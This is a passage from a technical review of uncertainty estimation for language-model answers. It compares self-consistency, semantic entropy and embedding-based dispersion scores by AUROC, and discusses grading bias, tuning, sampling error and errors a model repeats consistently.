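One can test the objection directly by comparing questions on which the model's answers agree equally often and checking whether distance still predicts errors. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* comes close to this with models that accept text, images and sound. It sampled six answers per question from each of two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5, and used a language model to sort them into groups.

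Self-consistency, the hard-group score, is the share of answers in the largest group. The two graded scores, the radial dispersion score (with Euclidean distance) and Semantic Volume, are computed from embeddings of the same answers. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Questions | Gemini: largest group | Radius | Volume | MiniCPM: largest group | Radius | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
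| Sound | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Images | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Both, multiple choice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Both, open answers | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

With Gemini, radius and volume average slightly higher than self-consistency, but only because of the questions about sound. On those questions, self-consistency scores below chance, so agreement among the answers was a sign of error. Hard groups do better in Gemini's other three rows and at least as well in all four of MiniCPM's.

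The study then compared only questions with the same share of answers in the largest group, so self-consistency had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Radius and volume reached about 0.75 on Gemini's sound questions, 0.64 on MiniCPM's sound questions and 0.57 to 0.59 on MiniCPM's image questions. In the other five combinations, their results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Embedding distance can therefore add information to a vote count, but often does not.

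Even these figures may overstate the value of distance, because part of what radius and volume added could come from the sizes of the smaller groups. Six answers split 3–3 and six split 3–1–1–1 have the same largest share, but their discrete semantic entropy differs.

The correctness test by Walha and colleagues provides another estimate for text. Semantic entropy with ten answers averaged 0.757 over their four combinations of model and dataset. The hard-group method of Hou and colleagues, which samples ten answers to each of several versions of the question, averaged 0.823. Spectral Uncertainty, which replaces those groups with a kernel on embeddings, averaged 0.833. Changing how the answers were sampled added 0.066, and switching to a kernel added only another 0.011.

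### Answer length and correctness labels

Grading mistakes can also bias an experiment toward one measure. Word-overlap grading is a common cause, because it can mark a long correct answer wrong when the reference answer is short. An invented example shows how much this can help a score that simply rises with answer length.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right, and a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones are long. The labels mark every long answer as wrong.

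| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 450, marked right | 150, marked wrong |
| Actually wrong | 300, marked wrong | 100, marked wrong |

A score that is high for long answers and low for short ones has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. Measured against the labels, its AUROC is 0.73, because 250 of the 550 answers marked wrong are long and score above every answer marked right. The other 300 are short and tie with the answers marked right.

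Answer length can affect both graded scores and hard groups, because longer answers tend to vary more, but word overlap responds most directly to a change in phrasing. Nguyen and colleagues used word-level F1 to mark short answers and ROUGE-L to compare them, and SNNE beat kernel language entropy by 0.02 to 0.07. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* used a language model as the judge, and kernel language entropy beat SNNE. It also prompted for sentences instead of brief answers, so the change in labels may not fully explain the reversal.

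The alphabet-size paper uses a language-model judge because ROUGE-L can reject correct paraphrases and acronyms, and because a suitable threshold depends on how wordy the model is. Such judges also make mistakes, but random mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. If half the answers are right and a judge randomly flips one label in ten, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a lead of 0.03 shrinks to 0.024, but the order of the scores stays the same on average. A judge that prefers certain styles or lengths would again introduce bias.

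McCabe and Huang checked how much their results depended on the judge. Their main judge rated how consistent an answer was with the reference, and a second judge gave only a yes or no. Both judges led to the same conclusions.

### Tuning and error margins

Many of the reported leads are small enough that tuning could have produced them. Sankalpana and colleagues tuned EGKE's bandwidth on the same datasets they used for the final comparison. For five of the six models, the tuning average matches the final results to three decimals, which suggests that they also used the same questions. With the next bandwidth in the grid, EGKE would have trailed semantic entropy by 0.023.

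Nguyen and colleagues also tuned SNNE's temperature, but it has too little effect to account for SNNE's lead.

Sampling error matters just as much. With 400 questions, half of them answered wrongly, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.022. The AUROC estimates for two scores computed from the same answers tend to be correlated, which makes their difference more precise. If the correlation is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of about 0.014, and it takes roughly 800 questions before a lead of 0.02 is twice its standard error.

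By this measure, few of the individual gaps between EGKE and semantic entropy are meaningful. Only four of the 30 exceed 0.03, and semantic entropy leads in three of those, all on arithmetic. Kernel language entropy's deficit in the same experiment is harder to dismiss, because it trailed by more than 0.03 with all six models on both SQuAD and BioASQ. Walha and colleagues used 300 questions per dataset, which is enough to distinguish their lead of 0.065 from noise, but not leads of 0.01 or 0.02.

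Averaging over many models and datasets makes small differences easier to detect, but most papers use the same few datasets, and most of the models are small. The more recent models include Llama 4 Maverick, Granite 4.0 H Small and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but there are too few results to say whether graded similarity becomes more or less useful as models improve.

### Errors that leave no spread

Grading cannot help when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Suppose it does so for a share $c$ of the questions it gets wrong, and that all its answers agree for a share $r$ of the questions it gets right. Any measure that gives full agreement the lowest score then has a limit:

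$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le(1-c)+\frac{c\,r}{2}$$

The first term assumes that the measure ranks every inconsistent error correctly. Consistent errors earn half credit against consistent right answers, because they tie, and no credit against the other right answers, because they rank below them. If $c=0.3$ and $r=0.8$, the limit is 0.82. A better similarity function or a different entropy cannot raise this limit. Graded scores can break some of the ties, but only by picking up differences in wording rather than meaning.

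Consistent errors might explain why so many measures reach similar AUROCs, although none of these experiments reports $c$. They might also explain why, in Walha and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 with Phi-4 but only 0.72 with Llama 4 Maverick. Kernel language entropy fell slightly further, from 0.86 to 0.72. A model that knows more may guess less often, so that repeated misconceptions make up more of its remaining errors. Mistakes in the reference answers would have a similar effect.

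Some errors that seem consistent change when the question is reworded. With paraphrased questions and more answers, the hard groups of Hou and colleagues reached 0.83 on Llama 4 Maverick's TriviaQA answers, and Spectral Uncertainty reached 0.85. The model had probably repeated the same wrong answer to one wording but answered another wording differently. If it gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, there is still no spread to measure.

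Spread can also appear without any error. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* includes 131 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". A model that answers "Asia" on one run and "Africa" on another is right both times. Graded similarity may lower the spread score if the encoder places the two continents close together, but it would do the same if both were wrong answers.

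A system needs evidence from outside the repeated answers to catch consistent errors. McCabe and Huang point to methods that slightly change the model's weights or compare its answers with those of other models. These methods can reveal a mistake that one model always makes, but they need more computation or access to the model's internals. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake.
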